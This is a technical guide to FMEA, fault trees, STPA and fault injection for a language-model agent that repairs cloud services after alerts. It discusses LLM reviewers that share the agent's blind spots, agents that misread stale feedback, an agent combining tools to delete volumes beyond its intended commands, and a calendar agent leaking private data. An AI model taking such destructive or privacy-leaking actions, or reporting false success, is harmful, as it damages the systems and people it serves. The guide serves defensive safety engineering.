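The team can work out most severities from its inventory, but a new agent has no failure record to base an occurrence score on. Tying each score to a frequency helps. In the hospitals Shebl and colleagues studied, a 5 meant once every six months and a 9 meant once every three or four days. On that scale, the shop's score of 5 for scaling on old metrics means one case in about 780 alerts (30 a week for 26 weeks).

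Confirming such a low failure rate takes many test runs. If n independent runs produce no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The team would need about 2,340 clean runs to support its rating of 5. Injecting faults can expose a gross underestimate in far fewer runs.

Informed guesses aren't very reliable either. The two hospital teams analysed the use of two antibiotics, and Shebl and colleagues compared their worksheets with three years of incident reports. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. The teams expected most of the failures they listed to recur at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Incomplete reporting by hospital staff may explain part of the gap.

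Severity scores copied from a published list may already account for detection. Syed and colleagues, for example, based their illustrative severity ratings on four criteria: the scope of the harm, whether it is reversible, how autonomous the agent is, and whether someone could detect the failure first. If the shop copied one of these ratings into its severity column and then scored detection separately, it would count detection twice.

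Language models can draft a worksheet quickly, and AWS Resilience Hub now includes AI-generated failure mode analysis. But *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such tools, finds that language models score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently and that people need to validate the results. The models are probably more useful for suggesting rows than for scoring them.

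The shop could add a column for the evidence behind each occurrence score, such as "40 test runs", "engineers' own mistakes last year" or "guess". For the most severe rows, it can often check whether the provider would allow the agent's request instead of estimating how often the agent would make it. An occurrence score of 1 is easy to defend if the provider rejects the request, but if the token permits it, a low score assumes that the agent will rarely make the request, and the team has no evidence for that yet.

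### How cloud providers adapt the method

Microsoft and Amazon both publish versions of failure mode analysis for cloud services, and neither version uses the RPN. Microsoft's guide for its Azure cloud starts with a flow, the steps a user takes, such as signing in, searching for a product and filling a cart. The team lists the components that each step needs. A dependency is strong if the application can't work without it and weak if losing it would affect only one feature. For each component, the team considers how an outage, an overload, an attack, a wrong setting or an operator's mistake would affect the user. The guide treats read and write failures separately because their effects and remedies differ.

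Microsoft's example worksheet, for a shopping site, gives likelihood in words and has a column for the extent of the outage. Misconfiguring the sign-in service has a medium likelihood and locks users out, while a regional database outage has a very low likelihood and could stop the whole site. The worksheet has no detection score, because the guide treats detection as monitoring that the team has to build.

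The alert agent doesn't appear in any customer's flow, so a team that only follows customers through the site will miss it. The shop should also draw the flow from the alert through the diagnosis to the change. It should be careful with Microsoft's advice that some very rare failures aren't worth the cost of mitigating. The advice makes sense for an outage across several regions, which is expensive to guard against and eventually ends. Losing the volumes is also rare, but the loss would be permanent, and the mitigation, removing a permission, takes little work.

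AWS's *Resilience analysis framework* (2024) starts from user stories, which are short descriptions of what a customer wants to do. For each component behind a story, the team asks questions in five categories: single points of failure, excessive load, excessive latency, misconfiguration and bugs, and shared fate. The last means that a failure crosses a boundary that should have contained it. Applied to the alert agent, the questions might produce these answers (all invented):

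| Category | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single point of failure | What if the language model's provider is down? | Nobody responds to alerts, because the monitoring system calls only the agent |
| Excessive load | What if 200 alerts arrive at once? | The agent reaches the provider's request limit halfway through a repair |
| Excessive latency | What if a diagnosis takes fifteen minutes? | The agent acts on metrics that no longer apply |
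| Misconfiguration and bugs | What if the agent's output is wrong? | It scales the wrong service |
| Shared fate | What does the agent share with the services it repairs? | The internal network, so one failure can stop checkout and cut off the agent's telemetry |

AWS advises teams to write down every failure they think of and not to worry about which category it belongs to. It suggests weekly or fortnightly sessions, each on a single component or failure mode, because no team will think of everything at the first attempt. The team then weighs the likelihood and impact of each failure against the cost of a remedy, and decides whether to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept the risk.

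AWS asks for leading and lagging indicators instead of a detection score. A leading indicator, such as a rising number of database connections, gives warning before the harm begins. A lagging indicator, such as connection errors, shows that the harm has begun. AWS wants at least a lagging indicator for every failure that the team plans to mitigate. That is enough for a slow database but not for the deletion, where the first lagging indicator would appear after the data was gone.

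AWS's *Build resilient generative AI agents* applies the five categories to seven parts of an agent system, from the language model to the monitoring, and replaces "misconfiguration and bugs" with "incorrect agent response". Much of its advice concerns keeping an agent available and fast. Most rows in the shop's checklist instead describe an agent that is running but does the wrong thing, so the shop would need far more detail under "incorrect agent response" than under the other four categories.

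AWS's guide *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* recommends cataloguing each agent's failure modes and naming an owner for each category. According to the guide, the category teams most often miss is disrupted business processes. In the shop, for example, the payment team might change the format of its release notes, causing the agent to choose the wrong version for a rollback even though every program works.

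### Fifty steps at 99%

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contrasts FMEA, which looks at individual components and functions, with fault tree analysis, which starts from an unwanted event at the level of the whole system. The difference matters even for a simple sequence of steps. If a task has fifty steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of completing the task is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%. An FMEA worksheet would list each step with a 1% failure rate, and none would look alarming. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 5,000 attempts.

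The alert agent's cases are shorter, with six steps each. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, the agent would complete about 94% of its cases, so nearly two of its thirty alerts a week would go wrong.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Agents sometimes notice a failed call and try again, which improves the odds. Failures may also cluster. If telemetry were out of date for 1% of tasks, and every step failed in those tasks but none failed in the others, each step would still fail 1% of the time, but 99% of tasks would succeed completely. A shared cause can therefore make a long chain of steps succeed more often than the formula predicts. It can also make safeguards that back each other up less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, because they can all fail at once.

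### A fault tree for a wrong change

To build a fault tree, the team starts with the event it wants to prevent and works down to the causes. It joins causes with an AND gate if all of them must happen, and with an OR gate if any one is enough. In this example, a second language model reviews each change that the agent proposes, and the shop can roll back a bad change. The probabilities are invented and apply to one proposed change.

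```
A wrong change stays in production
└─ AND
   ├─ The agent proposes a wrong change      0.02
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ it relies on old metrics         0.008
   │     ├─ it blames the wrong service      0.007
   │     └─ it picks the wrong environment   0.005
   ├─ The reviewer misses it                 0.10
   └─ The rollback fails                     0.05
```

An OR gate roughly adds the probabilities below it when they are small, so the three causes give 0.02. An AND gate multiplies them if the events are independent, which gives 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001. If each of the shop's 1,560 alerts a year leads to one proposed change, a wrong change would stay in production about once every six years.

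If the events are not independent, the correct formula is P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). The reviewer's figure must therefore be its chance of missing the mistakes that this agent makes. The team may have got its 0.1 by planting typical human errors for the reviewer to find. If the reviewer uses the same language model as the agent and misses 60% of the agent's errors, the estimate rises sixfold to 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.0006, or nearly one case a year, even though the diagram is unchanged.

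This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together for one shared reason. If the shop also uses the outdated metrics to decide whether to roll back, the rollback might fail in half of these cases instead of one in twenty. The probability then rises to 0.006, or about nine cases a year. A team can search for such causes by checking whether any event could appear in more than one branch of the tree. Here, "old metrics" belongs in all three branches because it misleads the agent, the reviewer and whoever decides on the rollback.

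### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

The 60% is invented, but some published figures are worse. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten language models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones. The strict reviewers rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. In the shop, that would block about half of all good repairs while checkout is down. None of the ten distinguished correct code from wrong code well enough to serve as the check. The reviewers included models from several developers, so using a different model as reviewer doesn't solve the problem by itself.

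Models vary a lot in how well they review their own work. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) had models translate old Python programs into the current version of the language and then check whether the behaviour had changed. Overall, they caught about 68% of the changes, but one model caught none of its own and another caught all of them. Several correctly explained how division differs between the two versions, then declared the behaviour unchanged even though that difference had broken their translation. An average from the literature therefore can't replace measuring the shop's own agent and reviewer.

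Catching errors isn't enough either. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models reviewing their own answers detected the most errors, but also rejected 35% of correct answers and had no significant gain in accuracy. A reviewer from another model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain. It needed 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

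*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for errors that a model can correct in someone else's text but leaves alone in its own output. This figure is not the share of errors that a reviewer misses. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), it comes from 14 open-source models without special training in reasoning. That paper proposes running the review in a fresh session, where the model sees the work as external text, but it didn't measure whether this removes the blind spot. Repeated reviews by one model also differ, sharing 52.2% of their findings in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026).

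Researchers disagree about how much it helps to use a reviewer model from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more often between models that come from the same developer and between models that are individually accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different providers were each right more than 90% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In their data, pairs of leading models from different providers shared about as many errors as pairs from the same provider.

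Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges with ρ = 0.21, the result is about 3.5. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones was only 0.07, so a small model may catch problems that a leading one misses, although it will also make many more mistakes. Comparing answers differs greatly from reviewing cloud changes, so the ratio of 7.7 may not carry over. Even so, the finding makes the 0.0001 in the shop's fault tree hard to defend without a measurement.

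### Monocultures and cascades

Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes that arise when one organisation runs several agents together, and warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe in combination. They call the reviewer's problem monoculture collapse. In their hypothetical example, five agents look for fraud in different ways, but all are variants of one language model. A new type of fraud uses phrasing that the model misreads, so all five miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Even different models may share training data and methods.

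The report distinguishes this from conformity bias, in which agents adopt each other's errors while they communicate. A reviewer built on an unrelated model could still accept a wrong diagnosis because the alert agent explained it confidently. The shop could reduce this risk by giving the reviewer the metrics and the proposed command without the agent's explanation. A script that rejects any request for zero copies has neither problem, since it doesn't use a language model or read explanations.

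Another of the six is the cascading reliability failure, in which one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input. In the report's example, a forecasting agent at a factory misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent moves workers from other products, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. These three agents do their jobs correctly with the number they received. The example is invented and the report omits severity estimates by design, so it helps a team find cascades but not rank them.

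A single agent can cause a cascade through the systems it operates. Suppose the alert agent misreads a traffic graph and raises checkout to twelve copies. The new copies open database connections until the database reaches its limit, and payment slows down. The slowdown triggers a second alert, which starts the agent again with no memory of its earlier change. The agent restarts payment, and customers who were paying lose their orders.

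On the worksheet, the needless restart had the lowest score of the three, and raising the number of copies might not have had a row. To find such sequences, the team can ask which alert the effect in each row would trigger and how the agent would respond.

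## Finding unsafe commands when no component is broken

Every worksheet row and every branch of a fault tree starts with something that goes wrong, but some losses happen even though each part does what its designers intended. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), a workshop by three Google employees, describes such a flaw in a design for showing road closures on Google Maps. A program receives a list of closed roads from an outside supplier, compares it with the previous list and sends Maps only the differences. Suppose the command to close 25th Street gets lost on the way. At the next comparison the street is on both lists, so the program never sends the command again and Maps keeps showing the street as open. The presenters conclude that no component failed. The design relies on Maps matching the last list, but the program has no way to check whether it does.

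System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe commands that can occur when no component is broken, and a team can start as soon as it has a design document. Leveson, whose accident model underlies STPA, treats safety as a control problem in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). She argues that software seldom breaks the way a valve does; when it causes harm, it is usually doing exactly what its developers intended, in a system where that behavior is unsafe.

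### Losses, hazards and the control loop

STPA has four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the system as control loops, list the unsafe commands, and work out how each could happen. The shop can apply these steps to one command, "roll back release". Klein and colleagues teach the method with the same command, but their controller is a human engineer.

Losses are outcomes that the shop can't accept, stated without any cause, such as losing sales or losing order records. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. Two hazards matter here:

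- Production runs a release that returns errors.
- Production runs a release that can't read all the current orders.

A hazard can exist before it causes any loss. If checkout returns errors while nobody is shopping, the shop loses nothing and still has time to act. Google's engineers stress this distinction in the USENIX article. A system can stay in a hazard state for weeks before an accident, so a team has far longer to step in than it does when a server goes down.

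Next, the team draws the control structure. A controller sends commands to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The controller contains a process model, which is its representation of the current state of the process. A conventional program keeps this model in its variables, while the alert agent gets it from the text of the alert, the runbook and the replies from its tools.

```
On-call engineer
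   │ policy, stop                ▲ reports, calls for help
   ▼                             │
Alert agent
   process model: which release is running, when the errors
   began, whether the old release can read the orders
   │ roll back                   ▲ error rate, release record
   ▼                             │
Checkout and its database
```

The USENIX article suggests checking each controller against four conditions from the cyberneticist W. R. Ashby: it needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the process and a way to observe the process. The alert agent has a goal and a command, but it may lack a way to observe the process, because no tool on its list shows which format the database currently uses for orders.

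The diagram must also include every other controller of the same process. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) lists conflicts between controllers among the causes that STPA can identify.

The paper also lists human decisions and design defects. In the shop, the program that publishes new releases also controls checkout. If its settings still specify the new release, it may reinstall that release minutes after the agent rolls it back.

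### Four ways for a rollback to be unsafe

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. STPA allows for four types, and the team puts each of them to every command (the cases are invented):

| Type | Unsafe rollback | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The new release returns errors, and the agent keeps restarting it instead of rolling back | The faulty release stays in production |
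| Given when unsafe | The agent rolls back after the database has moved to a format that the old release can't read | Checkout can't read the orders |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent rolls back while the database is still converting orders | Checkout can read only the orders not yet converted |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent runs out of time after four of ten copies have gone back | Two releases run side by side, and one can't read the other's orders |

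The checklist the shop compiled from published catalogues covers only the rollback to a release that can't read the data. A team could have thought of the other cases without STPA, but the four types make them harder to forget. Omissions are especially easy to miss, because an agent that does nothing leaves no bad command in the log.

The team then asks how each unsafe action could come about. The cause may lie in the controller's decision, in the feedback, on the command's way to the process, or in the process itself. Klein and colleagues apply this to an engineer who fails to roll back a faulty release, and the shop can do the same for its agent:

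| Where the cause lies | Human engineer, from Klein and colleagues | Alert agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Two teams share on-call duty, and the engineer thinks the other team will respond | The runbook recommends a restart, which clears the alert for a while |
| Feedback | Telemetry arrives late, or the alert goes to the wrong group | The error rate averages all services, so checkout's errors barely show |
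| Path of the command | The engineer lacks permission, and the release system reports this on a screen that nobody checks | The request times out, and the agent treats it as accepted |
| Controlled process | Someone has shut down a service that only the old release needs, so the old release can't start | The old release needs a setting that the agent changed an hour earlier |

### From stale feedback to an enforceable rule

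Suppose the agent checks a release record before each rollback. The record lists the releases to which checkout can safely return, and a program updates it every hour. On one afternoon, events unfold like this:

- **14:00.** The program updates the record. The old release can read the orders, so the record lists it as safe.
- **14:10.** The database finishes a planned conversion of all orders to a new format.
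- **14:25.** A burst of traffic slows checkout and triggers an alert.
- **14:27.** The agent reads the record, finds the old release listed as safe and rolls back. Checkout can no longer read any orders.

No component was broken. The conversion worked, the record was correct at 14:00, and the release system carried out the agent's command. The hazard arose because the agent's information about the database did not match its actual state. A more capable language model would probably have made the same choice given the same record.

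Turning the unsafe action around gives a constraint: the agent must never roll back to a release that can't read the current data. Putting that sentence in the prompt wouldn't help, because the agent already thought it was complying. The release system can enforce it instead:

```
Before rolling back a service:
  1. Lock the service. If a release or data conversion is
     already running, reject the request.
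  2. Read the current format from the database itself.
  3. If the target release can read that format, roll back.
     If it can't, or the format is unknown, reject the request.
  4. Release the lock. After any rejection, call the engineer.
```

Without the lock, a conversion could start between the check and the rollback, and the feedback would be stale again, this time by seconds. The rule also works only if developers correctly record which formats each release can read, so the team has to test those records too.

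Rejecting unsafe rollbacks makes it more likely that a faulty release stays in place, which is also unsafe, so a person has to be told about each rejection. Software can't enforce the opposite rule, "roll back whenever the new release is at fault", because that would require a correct diagnosis. It can only set a time limit, for example by calling an engineer if errors continue for ten minutes after a release.

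A correct command can also fail because it comes too late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA and related methods to a generic coding agent at an AI company, which the researchers reconstructed from public documents. It finds that slow monitoring and intervention can make valid control actions ineffective. If a rollback takes forty seconds and the on-call engineer needs five minutes to respond, the engineer can't use the shop's stop switch in time to stop the rollback, even if the switch works.

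### What Google reports

Google first used STPA in 2020, according to Klein and colleagues. Postmortems gave its reliability engineers little warning of failures that had never happened, and their diagrams of data flow between programs had become too large to search. A more basic reason, according to the USENIX article, was that Google had spent fifteen years mostly checking that its systems behaved as designed, and it needed a way to check whether the design was right.

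The article's main example is the program that cut a critical service's quota in 2021. STPA treats "reduce the quota" as a command that is unsafe if the new quota is smaller than the service needs. Engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated the new quota. They understood less about the usage figure it relied on as feedback, which was aggregated in a complicated way from several data collectors. Asking what would happen if that figure were wrong leads directly to the scenario behind the accident.

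A second feedback path was missing, so nobody was notified of the pending reduction during the safety delay. The system stayed in a hazard state for weeks, when a single message to the right engineer might have prevented the outage. The remedies the engineers found were mostly outside the quota program, in parts of the system that had seemed unrelated.

The article doesn't say whether the analysis came before the outage. The case is a good example of the method, but an analyst who already knows how an accident happened will find its cause more easily.

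Google claims that its analyses have taken engineer-weeks each and uncovered hundreds of scenarios, which teams could fix before they caused outages. For the road closures, Klein and colleagues put the effort at 26 engineer-hours with STPA at the design stage, compared with months in production, though they call the underlying chart a coarse characterisation. These accounts all come from people who promote STPA inside the company. They don't give the number of analyses, the share of scenarios that could really have happened, or outage rates before and after, and they don't compare STPA with another method on the same system.

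The same people say STPA is hard to spread. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus reports that training began in 2021 with a class of 40. Later, only about half the people registered for a three-day workshop attended, and most of those who did never tried STPA on their own systems. Participants in an earlier two-day course struggled to choose the right level of detail for a control structure. Control structures at Google typically have 10 to 15 boxes, but in one analysis with only four, the team saw at once that a controller lacked the feedback it needed to make decisions.

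### Rules for tools and data

The rollback rule covers only one command. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general method for deriving rules from hazards, which software outside the agent can then enforce. Its example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user's appointment for a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, revealing the reason.

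The researchers start with the people affected and what each of them values. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The researchers identify behaviour that could cause the loss and write a requirement that emails leave out private details unless the user allows them. A language model might interpret that requirement loosely, so they turn it into a specification about data and tools. Under the specification, people who aren't attending an event may not see its details, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that its recipient may not see.

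This is information flow control, in which software labels data and blocks forbidden movements between sources and destinations. Other specifications concern order, for instance that a notification must follow every change to an event. Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four tiers, which the shop could adapt:

| Tier | Calendar agent | Shop agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Always block | Private details in an email to someone who isn't attending | A rollback to a release that can't read the current data |
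| Always require | One email to each attendee after a change | A check of the error rate and the payment queue after a rollback |
| Allow without asking | The first notification after a change | A return to the previous release, if the format matches |
| Ask a person | Including private information in an email | Going back more than one release |

To enforce such rules, software needs information about what each tool does and what kind of data it returns. The researchers would extend the Model Context Protocol so that every tool must declare its capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and whether its output is trustworthy. A tool from an unknown supplier could have false declarations, and the software would then let forbidden data through.

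The evidence so far is a mathematical model of the calendar agent. Doshi and colleagues wrote it in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic, and used its analyser to search all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found leaks in the model without the rules but none once the rules were added, and the rules still allowed harmless sequences such as rescheduling a meeting and notifying the participants. This result covers only the modelled tools and sequences up to that length, and it assumes the labels are correct. Doshi and colleagues left the program that would intercept a real agent's tool calls to future work, so the experiment gives no figures for blocked attacks, false alarms or delays.

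Labels would be awkward for the shop. Once a log entry is in the agent's context, it can influence every later decision, and the agent starts by reading logs that contain customers' delivery notes. A strict rule against making changes after reading untrusted text would therefore block nearly every repair. Removing the notes before the agent sees the logs would be more practical, and would lose little useful information because delivery notes rarely explain a slow checkout.

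### A controller that nobody can draw

Analysts can apply STPA to AI agents even though nobody can write down the algorithm by which a language model chooses a rollback. Engineers often draw control diagrams for controllers whose algorithm they can read, but many controllers are people, so analysts have always had to deal with some whose algorithm they can't. Klein and colleagues' diagram has a box for the engineer's decision-making, and they don't need to know how the engineer's brain works to see that a rollback to an incompatible release is unsafe. The format check works just as well whether the agent misread the record, obeyed a planted instruction or chose at random.

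In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) similarly relate the weaknesses of AI agents to known human errors. They propose paying more attention to the system around an agent, instead of only trying to make the agent safe.

The objection is stronger when the team looks for causes. An analyst can ask an engineer which dashboards matter and when a rollback seems justified. A language model will answer the same questions fluently, but its answers may not describe what it does in the next incident. The team can instead list the facts a safe rollback depends on and consider what would happen if the agent rolled back when one of them was false. Tests are needed to find out whether the agent makes such mistakes, and how often.

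STPA examines only the commands that someone has drawn in the diagram. A valve controller can only open or close a valve, but the alert agent can combine its tools in ways their designers never planned, such as using a configuration edit to start a container that deletes a volume. The shop therefore has to include the commands that the token's permissions allow, as well as those in the tool list. If the diagram showed only the seven tools, the shop could answer every question about them and still miss the deletion.

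### STPA and FMEA on the same rollback

An FMEA worksheet for the rollback tool would probably start with the tool's function, which is to return checkout to a working release. It would likely list a release system that is down, an expired token and an agent that picks the wrong version. STPA can also reveal these failures, as problems on the command's path or in the agent's decision. It is more likely than FMEA to reveal that the agent never requests a needed rollback, that the release program undoes the agent's work, or that a record correct half an hour earlier is now out of date.

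A careful FMEA team may also list outdated information as a cause, as the shop did for scaling. But FMEA relies on someone thinking of the stale record, while STPA prompts the team to ask about every piece of feedback for every command.

That thoroughness takes time. Checking the agent's four commands that change something against the four types of unsafe command takes only 16 questions, but each answer depends on context. If four yes-or-no conditions affect whether a rollback is safe, that command alone has 16 contexts, or 64 combinations of context and type, and a fifth condition doubles the number. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes this potentially exponential growth as a major limitation. The shop could fill in a first FMEA worksheet in an afternoon or two, whereas a full STPA might take weeks and require an experienced guide.

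The results of both methods depend on who does the analysis. An FMEA team can overlook a failure mode, as the hospital teams overlooked missed doses. An STPA team can leave a controller out of its diagram, and then nobody asks the four questions about that controller.

STPA also doesn't show which problem to fix first. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, not by failure probabilities. The team therefore doesn't have to invent an occurrence score for an agent with no history, but it may end up with sixty unranked scenarios. Klein and colleagues plot possible fixes by impact and effort. The shop could instead add the STPA results to its worksheet and rank them with the severity-first rule from its FMEA.

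There is little evidence about which method finds more problems. Leveson says that very few scientific comparisons exist even with HAZOP, a method common in chemical plants that looks for deviations from normal operation, and that many of them compared experienced HAZOP teams with newcomers to STPA. She considers a comparison at a fertiliser plant the most useful. Qualified teams applied each method there without knowing about a past hydrogen fire at the plant. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a factor in the fire, a requirement to close a gas valve during a shutdown. Leveson has an obvious interest in STPA doing well, and results from a single plant are weak evidence of how STPA would compare with FMEA for a cloud agent.

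### Language models as hazard analysts

Much of STPA is repetitive, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to analyse a car's emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand, and concluded that ChatGPT might not be reliable enough without human intervention. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with Gemini on STPA and on the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in work can combine into an accident. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept to the requested format better. Neither model applied systems thinking when working alone, and both failed to build on their own earlier answers, which is a serious weakness in STPA because each step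 uses the results of the last.

The abstract of Kaya and colleagues' study describes a test of chatbots as safety analysts and doesn't mention agents operating a cloud. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the study as evidence that autonomous agents lose track of the situation during cascading cluster failures and may issue harmful repair commands. That danger may well be real, but this study isn't evidence for it.

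Later proposals keep people involved. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper, argues that a lighter process with help from language models could make hazard analysis routine for developers of machine-learning software. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built to address skipped steps. A language model proposes the losses, hazards, controllers and commands. Ordinary code then creates one slot for each combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill every slot or explain why that slot doesn't apply. Other code checks the result for vague wording and unverified standards.

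Even so, the results depended heavily on the model. For three physical systems (an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing), the average number of unsafe control actions listed ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. These counts measure only how much each model wrote, whether or not it was correct.

Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself, since a faulty analysis could lead engineers to approve an unsafe system. The hazards included a change of model between runs, unlogged calls, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. They used these hazards to derive eight principles for running the tool, alongside 21 for the analysis it writes. They then gave the tool 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing citations. Adding the 21 principles to its instructions raised the average safety score from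 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

Another result didn't hold up. An early run had suggested that the tool recognised all eight operating principles only when its instructions contained the full set. The researchers report that when they repeated the test with fixed settings, the tool recognised three of the eight with the full instructions and six with no instructions. The test searched for keywords, so it could detect whether an analysis mentioned a hazard but not whether the tool had understood it.

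The shop could use such a tool to draft the table for each command, preferably with a different language model from the one that runs the agent, since a shared model might miss the same danger twice. An engineer should draw the control structure first, because the code creates slots only for the commands it receives, and a model given seven tools may never add "delete a volume" as an eighth.

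## Injecting faults to see how the agent copes

The worksheet and the STPA tables contain predictions, for example that the shop's agent will remove copies of checkout during a sale if its metrics are old. Fault injection tests these predictions by causing the fault on purpose and recording what the agent does. Engineers have long done this to hardware and ordinary software. Netflix applied it to live online services to check that they could keep working, a practice called chaos engineering.

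### From a worksheet row to an experiment

*The Intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026) shows how to turn a hazard found with STPA into an experiment. In one example, involving a bank's chat agent, the hypothesis is that the system stays available when calls to the bank's own systems time out. Testers delay those calls by five seconds while many customers use the agent. The experiment fails if a customer sees a timeout and the bank never processes the transaction.

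The shop can do the same with its worksheet row on scaling (all details are invented):

- **Normal behaviour.** In staging, with traffic recorded during a sale, the agent answers an alert about slow checkout and leaves at least ten copies running.
- **Fault.** The metrics tool returns figures from twenty minutes earlier, before the sale began.
- **Expected response.** The agent notices the old timestamps and asks for newer figures or calls an engineer.
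- **Failure.** The agent reduces checkout to fewer than ten copies.
- **Limits.** The agent's token works only in staging. A script restores the ten copies after each run and stops the experiment if anything else changes.

To delay metrics without slowing down the real metrics system, the team can put a proxy between the agent and the tool. The proxy is a small program that passes on every call and alters selected replies. The same method works for replies from the language model and for messages between agents. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can inject faults in all three places. Where the fault is injected affects what the experiment tests. Delaying the metrics tool shows whether the agent waits for evidence, while delaying the language model shows whether the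 agent acts on outdated information.

Each run with a fault needs a matching run without one. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, ran every task under three conditions: without a proxy, with a proxy that changed nothing, and with a proxy that injected faults. Comparing the first two conditions shows whether the proxy itself disturbs the agent.

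Comparing one run with a fault to one without it isn't enough to measure the fault's effect, because an agent may take different steps even when nothing is wrong. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one message by one second in ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together. Runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only about 7 seconds, so a few slow runs accounted for most of the average increase. Some of the extra time may be ordinary variation between runs.

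The team also has to confirm that the fault occurred. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, no fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs with fault injection switched on, in some cases because the agent answered without calling any tool. Counting those runs as successes would make the agent look more robust than it is. The proxy should therefore log every fault it injects, in a place the agent can't read. The alert agent starts by reading logs, so a line such as "injected fault: stale metrics" would reveal the fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults from telemetry, removes all such markers from the data before passing it to a diagnostic method.

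### Six faults for the shop's agent

| Fault | How the team injects it | What the agent should do | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The rollback tool doesn't reply for two minutes | Check which release is running before trying again | It repeats the rollback at once, or gives up while checkout is still failing |
| Stale metric | The metrics tool returns figures from twenty minutes ago, with their true timestamps | Notice their age and ask for newer ones | It removes copies of checkout during a sale |
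| Partial response | The log search returns only the first 30% of the matching lines | Notice that lines are missing and narrow the search | It blames the wrong service because the decisive line is missing |
| Changed schema | The metrics tool starts giving the error rate as a percentage instead of a fraction | Notice the new unit, or report that the figure makes no sense | It reads 0.5% as 50% and rolls back a healthy release |
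| Success reported for an action that failed | The configuration tool replies "done" but changes nothing | Read the setting back | It closes the case |
| Duplicated execution | The proxy delivers "go back one release" twice | Compare the running release with the intended one | It leaves checkout two releases behind |

The team should judge each run by the system's final state, since an agent's closing message can be wrong. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) does this for simulated bookings by checking whether the right passenger has a confirmed seat. In the shop, a script would compare the number of copies, the running release and the settings with the expected values.

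AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running fault-injection experiments at least once a month, with written acceptance criteria for every scenario that cover the expected fallback, the tolerable loss of service and the recovery time. Writing the criteria before the experiment matters more with an agent than with a script, because an agent's explanation can make almost any outcome sound reasonable.

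### Faults that look like normal replies

Of the faults in the table, only the timeout is obvious to the agent. The others produce replies that look normal or nearly so, and several studies suggest that agents handle such faults much worse. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent set-ups on 12 kinds of fault and scored each kind out of ten. The average was about 9.2 for tools that failed to run properly but 4.8 for tools that returned poor data.

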